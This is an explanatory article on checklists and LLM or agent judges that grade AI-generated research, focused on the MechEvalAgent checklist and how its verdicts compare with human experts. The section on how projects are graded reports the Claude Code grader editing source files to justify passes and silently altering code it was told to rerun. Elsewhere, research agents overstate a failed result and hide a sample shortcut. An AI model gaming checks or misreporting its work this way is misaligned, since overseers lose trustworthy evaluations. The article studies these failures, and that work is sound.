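# Checklists and LLM judges for grading the coherence, reproducibility and generalisability of AI-generated research

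## What is graded, who grades it and how graders are compared

Automated grading of AI-generated research uses language models to check research done by other language models. An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, and current agents can go from a question to a finished paper with little human help. Because agents write papers faster than people can check them, several research groups have broken the question of whether research is sound into a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, and have a language model answer each one and give a reason. How far those answers can be trusted depends heavily on what the grader could open and run, and on how its developers measured its accuracy.

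### The research output

An agent's research output includes the plan (the goal, hypothesis and intended method), the code, the data, the execution log and the write-up. The execution log records the agent's commands, code runs, errors and results. The write-up is the paper or report that describes what the agent did and found.

Each part lets a grader check something that the others do not. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, want the plan so that a grader can compare it with the code and catch an agent that quietly replaced the intended method with one that gave more favourable results. The log can show whether a reported success came on the first run or the fortieth. The code and data let someone rerun the experiment.

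A paper alone is weak evidence that anyone ran the experiments it reports. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, listed twenty submissions to a single machine-learning conference, and more papers from the open repository arXiv, in which captions describe the numbers as placeholders or results are still marked "TBD". One abstract reports a 100.0% success rate at proving theorems, but the supporting table is captioned "Planning scenario, not measured results". Shah does not claim that AI wrote these papers or that anyone meant to deceive. These cases were easy to detect because the labels were left in. If the captions had been deleted, a reader with only the paper could not have told the invented numbers from measured ones.

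Reviewers do not have time to check the rest of the output. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024, and names AI tools as one cause of the growth. The number of reviewers is growing more slowly. For example, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the venue of Shah's twenty submissions, had 68% more submissions in 2026 than in 2025 but only 18% more reviewers. In explaining why ICLR now limits submissions per author, its program chairs note that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could do much of the work. They say people can now generate "paper-shaped objects" whose main claims they cannot verify themselves.

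Bai and colleagues found that human experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check one research output, which involved rerunning code as well as reading. At that pace, checking a single month of arXiv submissions would take almost 89,000 hours. This is a rough estimate, since many of those papers have no code to run.

### Coherence, reproducibility and generalisability

Graders of research outputs look for some mix of coherence, reproducibility and generalisability. Bai and colleagues' MechEvalAgent grades all three. Research is coherent if its plan, code, results and conclusions agree with each other and with the task the agent received. It is reproducible if the code runs and an independent rerun gives the reported results. It is generalisable if the finding or method also holds for another model, fresh data or a similar task.

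These are easy to confuse, and an invented project helps to distinguish them. A researcher asks an agent whether correcting the spelling in customer reviews helps a small classifier tell praise from complaint. The plan is to train the classifier five times with correction and five times without, and to compare accuracy on the full test set.

In one version of the example, the code runs on the first attempt and a rerun gives exactly the same results, 81.2% accuracy without spelling correction and 81.4% with it. The write-up concludes that spelling correction "substantially improves" accuracy. This project is reproducible but not coherent, because the 0.2-point gain is smaller than the usual difference between training runs and so does not support the conclusion.

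Now suppose the gain is six points, the code follows the plan and the conclusion fits the numbers, but the agent never saved its table of spelling corrections, so the script stops with an error on any other machine. That project is coherent but not reproducible. If restoring the table brings back the gain, but the gain disappears on hotel reviews or with a larger classifier, the project is coherent and reproducible but not generalisable. A result can also be generalisable without being reproducible. Spelling correction might help on every dataset anyone tries, even though the original script can't be rerun.

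A project can pass on coherence, reproducibility and generalisability and still be wrong. For example, the test set might contain near-copies of training reviews that differ only in their typos. Correcting the spelling turns them into exact copies, which the classifier has memorised. The claim that correction helps with unseen reviews would then be false, even though the plan, code and conclusion agree, a rerun gives the same six-point gain, and every new dataset collected by the same script also shows it.

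The three qualities also have little to do with whether a finding is new or worth having. The ICLR program chairs distinguish between the correctness and the significance of a paper. Correctness is whether convincing evidence accompanies the main claims, which the chairs regard as mostly objective but potentially a huge amount of work to verify. Significance is whether the finding is new, unexpected and important, which they regard as entirely subjective. Grading coherence, reproducibility and generalisability covers only part of correctness, so a sound, repeatable and widely applicable demonstration of something already well known would score very well.

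### Checklists, judges and their reasons

A rubric is a set of grading criteria, often weighted so that a failure on the main result can lower the score more than a failure on documentation. A checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all yes-or-no questions about a research output. Each question is a checklist item, which the grader marks pass or fail, though a few systems add "partial".

For the spelling project, an item might be "Do the reported results support the conclusion?" The grader would answer "fail" and add a rationale, a short reason for the answer to that one item. A useful rationale would be "the gain is 0.2 points, and the five runs differ from each other by more than that". A poor one would be "insufficiently justified", which gives a second person nothing to check. Some systems also produce a judge report, a longer written analysis of the whole research output that can include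 matters no item mentions.

Bai and colleagues chose yes-or-no items because these leave less room for subjective judgement and give answers that are easy to add up and to compare with people's. They acknowledge that when the evidence is mixed, a grader must still answer yes or no, so small differences in how it reads the question can change its answer.

There are two kinds of grader. An LLM judge is a language model that grades only the material in its prompt. An agent judge is a language model with tools to open files and, in some systems, run code. Given the write-up of the spelling project, an LLM judge could notice that 0.2 points is a small gain. It could discover that the table of corrections is missing only if the prompt included the list of files, and it could not check whether a rerun gives 81.4%. An agent judge could check both, but it would need more computing time and could go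 wrong in more ways, since its own rerun may fail for reasons unrelated to the project.

### How to compare a grader with a person

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same answer. It can be badly misleading when most items pass, as they often do.

Suppose a person and a machine grade the same 100 items. Each fails 20, and 10 of those fails are the same items. They agree on 10 fails and 70 passes, so their agreement is 80%. This is less impressive than it looks, because a grader that passed every item without reading it would match the person's 80 passes and also score 80%.

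Cohen's kappa is a correction for this. In the notation of Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, a large comparison of LLM judges, the formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement that the two graders actually reach and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would give them, considering how often each one says pass and fail. Zero is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. In the example both graders fail 20% of items and pass 80%. By chance they would both fail an item 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both pass it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. For the grader that passes everything, chance agreement is already 0.80, and kappa is exactly 0.

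Kappa is still a single number, and it does not tell which way a grader errs. A false pass is a pass given to flawed work, and a false fail is a fail given to sound work. Two further measures follow from them. Precision is the share of the grader's fails that are right, and recall is the share of all the real flaws that the grader caught. If the person's verdicts stand in for the truth, the first grader has a precision of 50% and a recall of 50%. A stricter grader that failed 40 items, including all 20 of the person's, would also reach 80% agreement:

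| Grader | Items failed | Fails shared with the person | False passes | False fails | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 20 items | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.38 | 50% | 50% |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| Strict | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0.55 | 50% | 100% |

Which grader is best depends on the use. The strict grader may suit a first filter before human review, since a person can throw out its 20 false alarms, but it would not suit a system that automatically rejects papers on a single fail. The grader that passes everything is useless, but some real models come close to it. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which four of six OpenAI models accepted nearly all of 137 manuscripts from a conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter.

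Kappa also depends on the mix of passes and fails, so values from different sets of items can't be compared directly. Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges, including GLM-5, on JudgeBench, a benchmark in which the judge has to choose the correct one of two answers. GLM-5 matched the reference labels on 80.4% of items, almost the same agreement as in the example above, but its kappa was higher, at 0.60. Those two figures imply that chance agreement was close to 50%, compared with 68% in the example, which explains the higher kappa. When fails are very rare, a single disagreement can also change kappa a lot. If a person fails 2 items out of 100 and the grader misses one of them, agreement drops from 100% to 99%, while kappa drops from 1 to 0.66.

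A grader can agree with itself across repeated runs and still be wrong in the same way each time. Norman and colleagues ran their judges several times on the same items and also swapped the order of the two answers. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, was highly repeatable, with a reliability above 0.95, yet it favoured one of the two positions in about 69% of its verdicts, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

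### Whose verdict is the standard?

All of these measures need a human verdict to compare with, and there are two common ways to get one. In a blind comparison, people grade the work before seeing the machine's answer. In an endorsement, they see the machine's answer and say whether they approve of it. Bai and colleagues used both methods. Their experts graded each research output independently with the same checklist as the machine, and also rated the machine's evaluation from 1 to 5.

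Endorsement and blind comparison measure different things, and endorsement will usually make the machine look better. A person who reads a confident, specific rationale has to do extra work to reject it, and may never look for flaws that the machine missed. One advantage of endorsement is that people can recognise a flaw they had overlooked, whereas a blind comparison would count it against the machine for reporting that flaw.

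That matters because human graders also make mistakes. In one project that Bai and colleagues examined, the human grader faulted the research agent for switching to another language model, GPT-2 Medium, without justification. But the code switches only if the first model fails to load, which explains the change. The experts had limited time, and only one graded each output, so there is no way to know how often two experts would have disagreed.

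Human reviewers sometimes use language models in reaching their verdicts, even when this is banned. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) surveyed reviewers at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, after an experiment that had assigned some of them to a ban on language models. Of the respondents under the ban, 22.5% reported using one anyway.

Errors in the standard can change a grader's scores a good deal. For the first grader in the table, suppose somebody rechecks the code for the 10 items that only the machine failed and finds real flaws in 6 of them. If the person's 20 fails were all correct and nobody missed anything else, 26 items had flaws. The machine's precision rises from 50% to 80% and its recall from 50% to 62%, although its answers haven't changed. The person, whose verdicts were used as the standard, caught 77% of the flawed items.

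## The MechEvalAgent checklist, item by item

MechEvalAgent is an agent judge that reruns the code of the projects it grades. Bai and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and Carnegie Mellon University, released it in February 2026, and their paper is on the ICML 2026 programme. Its checklist has 23 items covering coherence, reproducibility and generalisability.

All the projects MechEvalAgent graded are in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. Researchers in this field often look for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce one behaviour. In a language model, many of these components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

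In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. To check the circuit, they replaced every other head's output with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names, so that those heads carried no information about who was who. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's performance.

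Co-author Chenhao Tan explained the choice of field in a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*. Tan called mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, toolkits already exist, and researchers can test a claim directly by switching off the components it mentions. In *MechEvalAgent*, a blog post about an early version of the system, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) add that studies in the field tend to follow the same pattern. These advantages also limit how far the results carry over to other fields. MechEvalAgent usually grades an agent-made project in under 30 minutes, which would be impossible if a rerun required a month of training or experiments on mice.

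### One project from prompt to verdict

Bai and colleagues graded 30 projects. In ten, a research agent had to replicate a published finding, and its prompt gave the task, the set-up, a hypothesis and some possible methods. In another ten, the agent investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm, or why models struggle to write exactly the number of words a user wants. Its prompt gave only the question and some suggested methods, so it had to come up with its own hypothesis. The remaining ten were code repositories from research done by people.

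One replication project was the indirect-object task. The research agent worked in Scribe, a tool that connects agents to notebooks and automatically records their code and its output. A notebook is a file that stores blocks of code with their output, so it also contains much of the execution log. The agent had to deliver a plan, the code, a walkthrough of how to run it, and a write-up.

This standard format lets graders apply the same items to every project. Bai, Holtzman and Tan argue that without it, graders judge presentation more than substance. They also want agents to keep their dead ends in the record, since these show whether an agent revised its hypothesis when the evidence went against it.

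Separate agents, all running on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, then grade different groups of items. One compares the plan, code, results and conclusions. Another also receives the original prompt and checks whether the research agent followed it. A code evaluator goes through the notebook block by block and runs it.

A replicator agent repeats the experiment in a fresh session from the plan and code. It has no access to the original write-up, so it can't copy the conclusions or work backwards from the reported numbers. It writes up its own results, and another agent compares them with the original. Finally, an agent looks for a new model, new data or a similar task on which to try the finding, and has up to three attempts.

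The system saves its verdicts and rationales in a small structured file. It also writes a judge report and keeps a notebook of everything it ran, so a person can check how it reached a verdict. Bai and colleagues graded each project three times.

The graders didn't always follow their instructions. In early runs, Claude Code sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, even though the prompt forbade it. Stricter prompts nearly eliminated this. But when told to copy and rerun the exact code, it still occasionally ran only selected functions or silently changed the copy. A pass on a code item is therefore weaker evidence than a clean rerun by a person, unless someone also reads the grader's notebook.

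### The items and how many projects failed them

The table paraphrases the 23 items. The counts are converted from the percentages Bai and colleagues report. For example, 3.3% of 30 projects is one project. A project passes an item only if it passes in all three gradings. The TS items apply only to the 20 agent-made projects, because the human repositories had no prompt.

| Item | Wording, in short | Projects failed |
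|---|---|---|
| CS1 | Conclusions match the results recorded in the notebook | 1 |
| CS2 | A plan exists and the code carries out all its steps | 7 |
| CS3 | Effects are clearly bigger than baseline behaviour or normal variation | 2 |
| CS4 | Key design choices and intermediate conclusions have explicit justifications | 7 |
| CS5 | Key results have error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests | 24 |
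| TS1 | The plan's goal matches the goal in the prompt | 1 of 20 |
| TS2 | The plan's goal matches the goal in the prompt | 2 of 20 |
| TS3 | The plan's method follows the prompt and covers the required analyses | 2 of 20 |
| TS4 | Tests confirm that each circuit component does what the plan hypothesised | 2 of 20 |
| C1 | The block runs without error | 22 |
| C2 | The block correctly computes what it is meant to compute | 20 |
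| C3 | The block repeats another block without adding information | 19 |
| C4 | The block does not contribute to the project's goal | 11 |
| RP1 | The plan and walkthrough are enough to reconstruct the experiment | 0 |
| RP2 | The software, models and data can be restored and run | 1 |
| RP3 | Results of the rerun are stable across several runs | 0 |
| RP4 | If there is a demo, it works and shows the claimed result | 0 |
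| DE1 | Results of the rerun are within 5% of the original | 11 |
| DE2 | The rerun leads to the same conclusions | 1 |
| DE3 | The rerun's write-up contains nothing unsupported by the original | 0 |
| GT1 | The finding holds in at least one example on a new model | 3 |
| GT2 | The finding holds in at least one example on new data | 1 |
| GT3 | A new method works in at least one example on a similar task | 1 |

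### Coherence: CS1 to CS5 and TS1 to TS4

The grader can check the CS items using only the research output. For CS1 it compares sentences in the write-up with output in the notebook, and for CS2 it compares the plan with the code. One repository of human research, from a study on erasing concepts from language models, failed CS2 because it has no code for two things its paper reports: adversarial attacks and an analysis using probes (small classifiers that read information out of a model's internals).

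CS3 and CS5 are about whether an effect is large and certain enough to support the conclusion. CS4 is much broader, covering "all key design choices". The grader has to decide which choices are key, and a long project will almost always have some choice that nobody explained.

Bai and colleagues published the full CS output for the indirect-object project. The research agent had written that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis. It tested the circuit using the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word, and the logit difference is how much higher "Mary" scores than "John". The agent divided the circuit's average logit difference by that of the full model. A perfect circuit would get 100%, and one with no preference between the names would get 0%. This one got −4.2%, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. Wang and colleagues' circuit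 got 87% on essentially the same measure.

| Item | Verdict | Rationale, in short |
|---|---|---|
| CS1 | Fail | The write-up claims strong support, but the circuit test gives −4.2% |
| CS2 | Pass | The code carries out all five steps of the plan |
| CS3 | Fail | At −4.2%, the circuit is worse than random |
| CS4 | Fail | Attention thresholds are arbitrary, and −4.2% contradicts the conclusion |
| CS5 | Fail | There are no error bars, confidence intervals or tests |

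These rationales are good because anyone can look up the −4.2% and see that the grader is right. The pass on CS2 is also correct, since an agent can follow its plan and still get a bad result. But the −4.2% appears in three of the four fails. Somebody who counted failed items would conclude this project had four problems, when it had one very serious problem, some unexplained thresholds and no statistics.

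The grader also records similar flaws under different items. In a project on how models recognise unanswerable questions, it noted that removing the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit matters. That looks like a CS1 failure too, but only one of the 30 projects failed CS1, and it appears to be the indirect-object project. The CS1 count may therefore understate how many projects had conclusions at odds with their results.

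Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent described −4.2% as strong support because it had memorised the published finding. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think this is possible in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run any experiments, and it listed the exact heads and their roles. When it analysed the same circuit as part of a research agent, it never mentioned that it recognised the task.

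The agent in that system also used the experimental evidence at least to some extent, rather than relying on memory alone. When Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled values, the agent's accuracy dropped sharply once the shuffled values made up more than about 70% of the mix. The project that Bai and colleagues graded also has a simpler possible explanation than memory. Its prompt supplied the hypothesis, and the agent may just have reported that it was right.

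Passing CS2 also depends on how closely the grader reads the code. Tan describes a similar project from the early work in which the agent's "validation" step only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had started with. A grader looking for a validation step would find one, but would have to understand what validation means in this field to see that the step was worthless.

In the TS group, on following instructions, TS1 and TS2 have the same wording in the published checklist. Bai and colleagues write elsewhere that this group covers whether the agent pursued the specified hypothesis, so TS2 was probably meant to be about the hypothesis rather than the goal. One project failed TS1 and two failed TS2, so either the graders used a fuller version in which the items were different, or they gave different answers to the same question.

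TS4 fits poorly with TS1 to TS3, which compare a plan with a prompt and take a minute of reading. TS4 requires experiments to confirm the role of every component in the circuit. An agent could follow its instructions perfectly and still fail TS4 because the hypothesis was false, even though finding that out would be a respectable scientific result.

### Reproducibility: C1 to C4, RP1 to RP4 and DE1 to DE3

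The C items concern individual blocks of code. Twenty-two of the 30 projects failed C1, but it seems that one block with an error is enough to fail a whole project. Most of the code evidently could run, since only one project failed RP2, on restoring and running the software. Bai and colleagues explain that errors in agent-made notebooks often come early and that the agent fixes them in later blocks. For example, an agent might try to read an entry that doesn't exist, get an error, and then list the available entries.

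This puts C1 at odds with the standard format, which is supposed to preserve dead ends. An agent that deleted its failed blocks would do better on C1 than one that kept them. C1 also doesn't distinguish harmless errors from serious ones. One of the human repositories, on how language models track characters' beliefs, contains a notebook that won't open because it lacks a closing brace. That gets the same "fail" as a typing mistake that the agent corrected a minute later.

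C2 matters more because a block can run without error and still use the wrong formula or read the wrong column. Twenty projects failed this item, but only one failed DE2, the item on whether the rerun led to the same conclusions. Perhaps the agents fixed most of the mistakes in later blocks, or the mistakes were too small to affect the conclusions. The replicator, working from the same plan and code, may also have repeated some of them.

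C3 and C4 describe faults, while the other items describe what a good project does. If a block repeats an earlier one, the statement in C3 is true, so a person or model reading it literally could reasonably mark it as a "pass". Bai and colleagues evidently intend a "fail", since they treat redundancy as a failure, so a literal reader would reverse every verdict on the item. Rewriting C3 as "The block adds new information" and C4 as "The block contributes to the project's goal" would easily fix this.

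The content of C3 also caused problems. It makes an exception for blocks that correct earlier mistakes, but the grader sometimes failed such blocks even when it wrote in its rationale that they fixed an error. It also failed projects in which the agent had copied a block to run it on different inputs instead of writing a reusable function. Copying code this way is untidy, but it doesn't affect whether the results are reproducible.

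The RP items are about whether a project can be rerun, and the DE items are about whether the rerun gives the same results. Almost no project failed an RP item. The concept-erasing repository passed every item, including RP1, even though it lacks the code for two of its reported experiments, which Bai and colleagues themselves say limits its reproducibility. A pass on RP1 therefore doesn't mean that someone could reconstruct everything in the paper.

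The acronym project shows what the DE items can catch. It was a replication of *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, in which García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) found a circuit of eight attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to turn a phrase like "The Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". To make sure the model wasn't just recalling familiar acronyms, they built a dataset of 800 unusual ones, such as "WVZ" for "Wreck Vibe Zipper".

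The research agent evaluated its circuit with a correlation between logits and reported 0.66. The replicator found an overlapping set of components but got 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three gradings. The results differed because one line of the agent's code calculated the correlation on only the first 20 examples, which its write-up did not mention. The replicator followed the stated instructions and used the full dataset. The human expert who checked the project reported no problem with it.

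The rise from 0.66 to 0.72 is about 9% of the original value, so the project failed DE1, which allows a deviation of 5%. The difference is not alarming, because the replicated result was better than the original and 20 examples is a tiny sample. If the agent calculated an ordinary correlation across those 20 examples, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.66 would run from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. The problem was that a reader would have assumed the number came from the whole dataset. DE1 led the grader to this problem, but if the first 20 examples had given 0.69, the project would have passed and the undisclosed shortcut might have gone unnoticed.

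A flat 5% tolerance is a crude rule in other cases too. In the invented spelling project, where accuracy with correction was 81.4%, DE1 would accept a rerun anywhere from about 77.3% to 85.5%, including results where correction clearly made the classifier worse. The rule is far too strict for the indirect-object circuit. Five percent either side of −4.2% is roughly −4.4% to −4.0%, so a rerun that gave 0% would fail, although both results mean that the circuit doesn't work. A better rule would compare the difference between the original result and the rerun with the normal variation between runs, but that requires statistics most of these projects lacked.

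Eleven projects failed DE1 and one failed DE2, so in at least ten projects some numbers shifted by more than 5% without changing the conclusions. No project failed DE3. This item partly checks the replicator, because a replicator that remembered the published paper might add findings that appear nowhere in the project.

### Generalisability: GT1 to GT3

The GT items are the easiest to pass. Each requires only one successful example, and the agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. If a finding holds in a share $p$ of possible settings, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

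$$1 - (1 - p)^3$$

If the three attempts were independent, a finding that holds in 30% of settings would pass about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and one that holds in only 10% would pass about 27% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since the agent chooses where to look and will probably choose models similar to the original, which could make a pass even more likely. Readers would learn much more from the number of successful attempts than from a single pass.

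All the failures on these items came from the human repositories. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to code written for one model architecture, whereas the agents' tasks were not tied to any architecture. Even the agent's indirect-object project did not fail on generalisability, although its circuit did not work on the original model. The grader may have tested a looser claim, such as that some heads copy names, which could well be true of another model whatever the agent found. A sensible checklist would grade generalisability only after a project had passed on its main result.

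It is also unclear what it means for a finding to generalise. Tan notes that human reviewers disagree about whether it means a method works on other tasks, an insight holds for other models, or the broader idea applies in similar contexts. The early version of MechEvalAgent had a "question designer" that invented new situations to test whether an agent that had read the findings could predict the outcomes. Bai, Holtzman and Tan admitted that it "often misses the point". The published GT1 and GT2 still require a finding to be "predictable" in the new setting, which is probably left over from that design.

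### What failed across the 30 projects

Bai and colleagues report average failure rates of 27.3% for the CS items, 8.8% for instruction following, 60.0% for code quality and 13.3% for replication. The replication figure averages only DE1 to DE3, and would be about 6% with the four RP items included. The three generalisability items average just under 6%.

The table records 138 fails. Of these, 72 are for the C items, which cover errors, incorrect logic, repeated code and unnecessary code, and 24 are for missing statistics. Together these make up about 70% of the fails. Some of the C2 fails may be serious, but many of the others concern untidy notebooks, so the total is a poor measure of how many projects had unsound conclusions.

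The clearest result is on CS5, which all 20 agent-made projects and four of the ten human repositories failed. Without error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, a reader can't tell whether an effect would hold in a different sample of sentences. Graders can easily confirm this failure by reading the write-up, so CS5 depends much less on their judgement than C2 or CS4 does. It might be fairly easy to improve results on CS5 by telling research agents to report uncertainty, although they could still calculate it badly.

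Overall pass rates barely differed between the types of project, at 75.0% for replications, 75.7% for open questions and 78.9% for the human repositories. The better human record on CS5 alone accounts for about three points, nearly the whole gap. The small gap doesn't mean that agents do research almost as well as people, because the two groups had different tasks and slightly different items, and the unweighted average counts a repeated block of code as heavily as a circuit that doesn't work. Human experts gave the same answers as MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of items, but that agreement doesn't correct for the equal weighting.

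## MechEvalAgent's verdicts beside those of human experts

Bai and colleagues checked MechEvalAgent's verdicts by having three human experts grade the same 30 projects. Their earlier blog post, *MechEvalAgent*, lists "How do we evaluate the evaluators?" among the things that remained hard, and Tan said in the talk that the group did not yet know how.

The experts were all co-authors of the paper, and each project had only one human grader. They used the same checklist and instructions as MechEvalAgent, so they also had to rerun the code and test each finding in a new setting. As co-authors, they knew what the confusingly worded items were supposed to mean. Outside experts would have had no stake in the result and would probably have agreed with MechEvalAgent less often.

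### Agreement, issues and time

| Projects | Agreement with the expert | Expert's average time | MechEvalAgent's usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replications | 86.4% | 1.0 hours | Under 30 minutes |
| Open questions | 80.5% | 2.3 hours | Under 30 minutes |
| Human repositories | 80.5% | 3.35 hours | About an hour |

The average agreement is 82.5%. The higher figure for replications depends on about 13 answers out of 220, so it may not mean much. MechEvalAgent was faster on every type of project, but it graded each project three times, and somebody still has to check its reports. Grading a replication three times in a row could take longer than the one hour the expert took.

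Agreement varied a lot between items, but was 90% to 100% on most of the consistency items (CS1 to CS5) and on RP1 to RP3, which cover whether someone could rerun the project. The RP figures are weak evidence because almost every project passed those items, so a grader could match the expert almost every time by passing everything. Agreement on CS5, which covers error bars and statistical tests, is more informative because 24 projects failed it and six passed.

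On C3, which concerns repeated code, MechEvalAgent and the human experts agreed on only 30% to 40% of the 30 projects. Most of the disagreements were over copied blocks of code, which MechEvalAgent marked as failures and the experts accepted.

GT3 asks whether a new method works on a similar task. For the replications, agreement between the experts and MechEvalAgent was 30%. MechEvalAgent did not fail any replication on this item, so the disagreements can't come from flaws that only MechEvalAgent detected. Bai and colleagues attribute them to different interpretations of what counts as a new method. A replication usually has no new method, so some graders may have treated the item as not applicable while others passed it. The experts were stricter on GT1, which concerns new models. MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only a loose version of the finding, such as whether the early layers of another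 model play a similar role, which the experts did not consider enough.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 issues that the experts found, and it reported another 51 that they had not. Bai and colleagues put the share of issues that only MechEvalAgent found at 22.6% for coherence, 55.3% for reproducibility and 57.1% for generalisability.

They also report averages of 1.57, 2.83 and 0.17 such issues per project for the same three qualities. Across 30 projects, these averages add up to about 137 issues, which can't be right if the total is 51. But 137 is very close to the 138 fails of any kind that MechEvalAgent recorded, and the figures for reproducibility and generalisability match exactly, at 85 and 5. The averages probably count all of MechEvalAgent's fails, including those the experts also found.

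### What "above 80%" is worth

The paper's abstract reports agreement "above 80%". How good this is depends on the share of items that passed, but the paper does not give the total number of items. The full checklist, without the item on demos, would provide about 620, with 22 for each agent-made project and 18 for each human repository. With 82.5% agreement, that would mean about 108 disagreements, but only 71 issues were found by one side alone. Either the comparison covered about 400 items, or some disagreements, perhaps including those over GT3, did not count as issues.

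Bai and colleagues do not report Cohen's kappa. The estimates below are not theirs, and they treat each issue as one checklist item. With 400 items, both sides failed 67 and both passed 262, so they agreed on 82%. The machine failed 118 items, or 29.5%, and the experts failed 87, or 21.75%. Chance agreement is then

$$p_e = 0.295 \times 0.2175 + 0.705 \times 0.7825 \approx 0.62$$

and kappa is about 0.54. The same calculation with 620 items gives 0.59.

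| Assumed number of items | Agreement | Agreement if a grader passed everything | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 82% | 78% | 0.54 | 80% |
| 620 | 89% | 86% | 0.59 | 84% |

A grader that passed every item without checking it would agree with the experts on 78% to 86% of items, so agreement above 80% is weak evidence by itself. The kappa values show that MechEvalAgent does much better than such a grader, although it is far from interchangeable with the experts. Norman and colleagues found a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, where a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48.

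The last column gives balanced accuracy, which avoids a problem with kappa. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that kappa can fall towards zero when one answer is rare, even if the grader is good at spotting it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real fails the grader caught and the share of real passes it recognised. A grader that passes everything gets 50%. MechEvalAgent gets 80% to 84%, but these figures treat the experts' verdicts as correct, and some of them were wrong.

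These estimates are rough because the total is missing. The issue counts and the agreement percentages may also come from different gradings, since the 118 issues from MechEvalAgent are fewer than its 138 recorded fails.

The biggest gap in the comparison is that no two experts graded the same project, so it doesn't show how often experts would agree with each other. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) includes such a check. Three experts reviewed the same 25 records of AI agents doing research, which a language model had also labelled. The experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels and with the model on 95.7%. The labelling task was different, so these numbers don't carry over to MechEvalAgent's checklist. MechEvalAgent's 82.5% agreement with the experts would make it a clearly worse second grader than a person if two experts agreed on 93% of the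 checklist, but about as good if they agreed on only 80%.

### What the rationales added

MechEvalAgent's rationales were usually more specific than the experts'. In the project on unanswerable questions, the expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient. MechEvalAgent wrote that nothing justified the final size of the circuit, and cited the test in which removing the circuit did less damage than removing random components. For the repository on erasing concepts, the expert noted that some results had no accompanying code, while MechEvalAgent named the two missing experiments. A researcher could act on MechEvalAgent's comments straight away, but would have to ask the expert what to fix.

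Sometimes the expert gave the better explanation. Both found a broken notebook in the repository on characters' beliefs, but MechEvalAgent apparently reported only that the file was not runnable, while the expert explained that it would not open because its closing braces were missing.

In the project on uncertainty, MechEvalAgent's verdict on the switch to GPT-2 Medium was right and the expert's was wrong. Using the experts' verdicts as ground truth would count MechEvalAgent's correct verdict as a missed flaw.

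In the project on multilingual instructions, the expert found a problem that MechEvalAgent missed. The research agent had reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron it described as important, but the expert found that this number came from a single translation task, not from the average over the full task.

This mistake is very similar to the undisclosed 20-example subset in the acronym project, which the machine caught and the expert missed. The machine had an advantage in that case because its rerun gave a different number. A rerun can't reveal a mislabelled number if the replicator makes the same choice as the original agent, which may have happened in the multilingual project.

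Bai and colleagues suggest that machines rerun code and check outputs while people judge interpretation, scope and novelty. They say the 20 issues that only experts found needed broader context. The multilingual example doesn't fit this description very well, because tracing a reported number back to the calculation behind it is the kind of checking that machines are supposed to be good at.

### Are the 51 extra issues real?

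The error rates depend heavily on whether the experts accept the issues that only MechEvalAgent found. If all of those issues were false alarms, 43% of the issues it reported were wrong. If they were all real, the experts missed more than a third of the problems. The table assumes that the experts' own 87 issues were all real and that there were no other issues to find.

| Extra issues that are real | Machine's precision | Machine's recall | Experts' recall |
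|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 77% | 100% |
| 26 of 51 | 79% | 82% | 77% |
| All 51 | 100% | 86% | 63% |

Bai and colleagues count all 51 as issues that people overlooked. They rely mainly on the experts' rating of the machine's evaluations, which averaged above 4.7 out of 5 for each group of items. This rating is an endorsement rather than a blind comparison, and it covers only one of the three gradings. It also applies to the evaluations as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of the 51 issues anyone confirmed in the code.

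The experts rated MechEvalAgent's verdicts above 4 on average for every item, including C3, even though they had answered C3 differently on most projects. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that MechEvalAgent's stricter view of repeated code is reasonable, and it may be. But since the experts gave high ratings to verdicts that contradicted their own, the ratings can't establish which verdicts were right.

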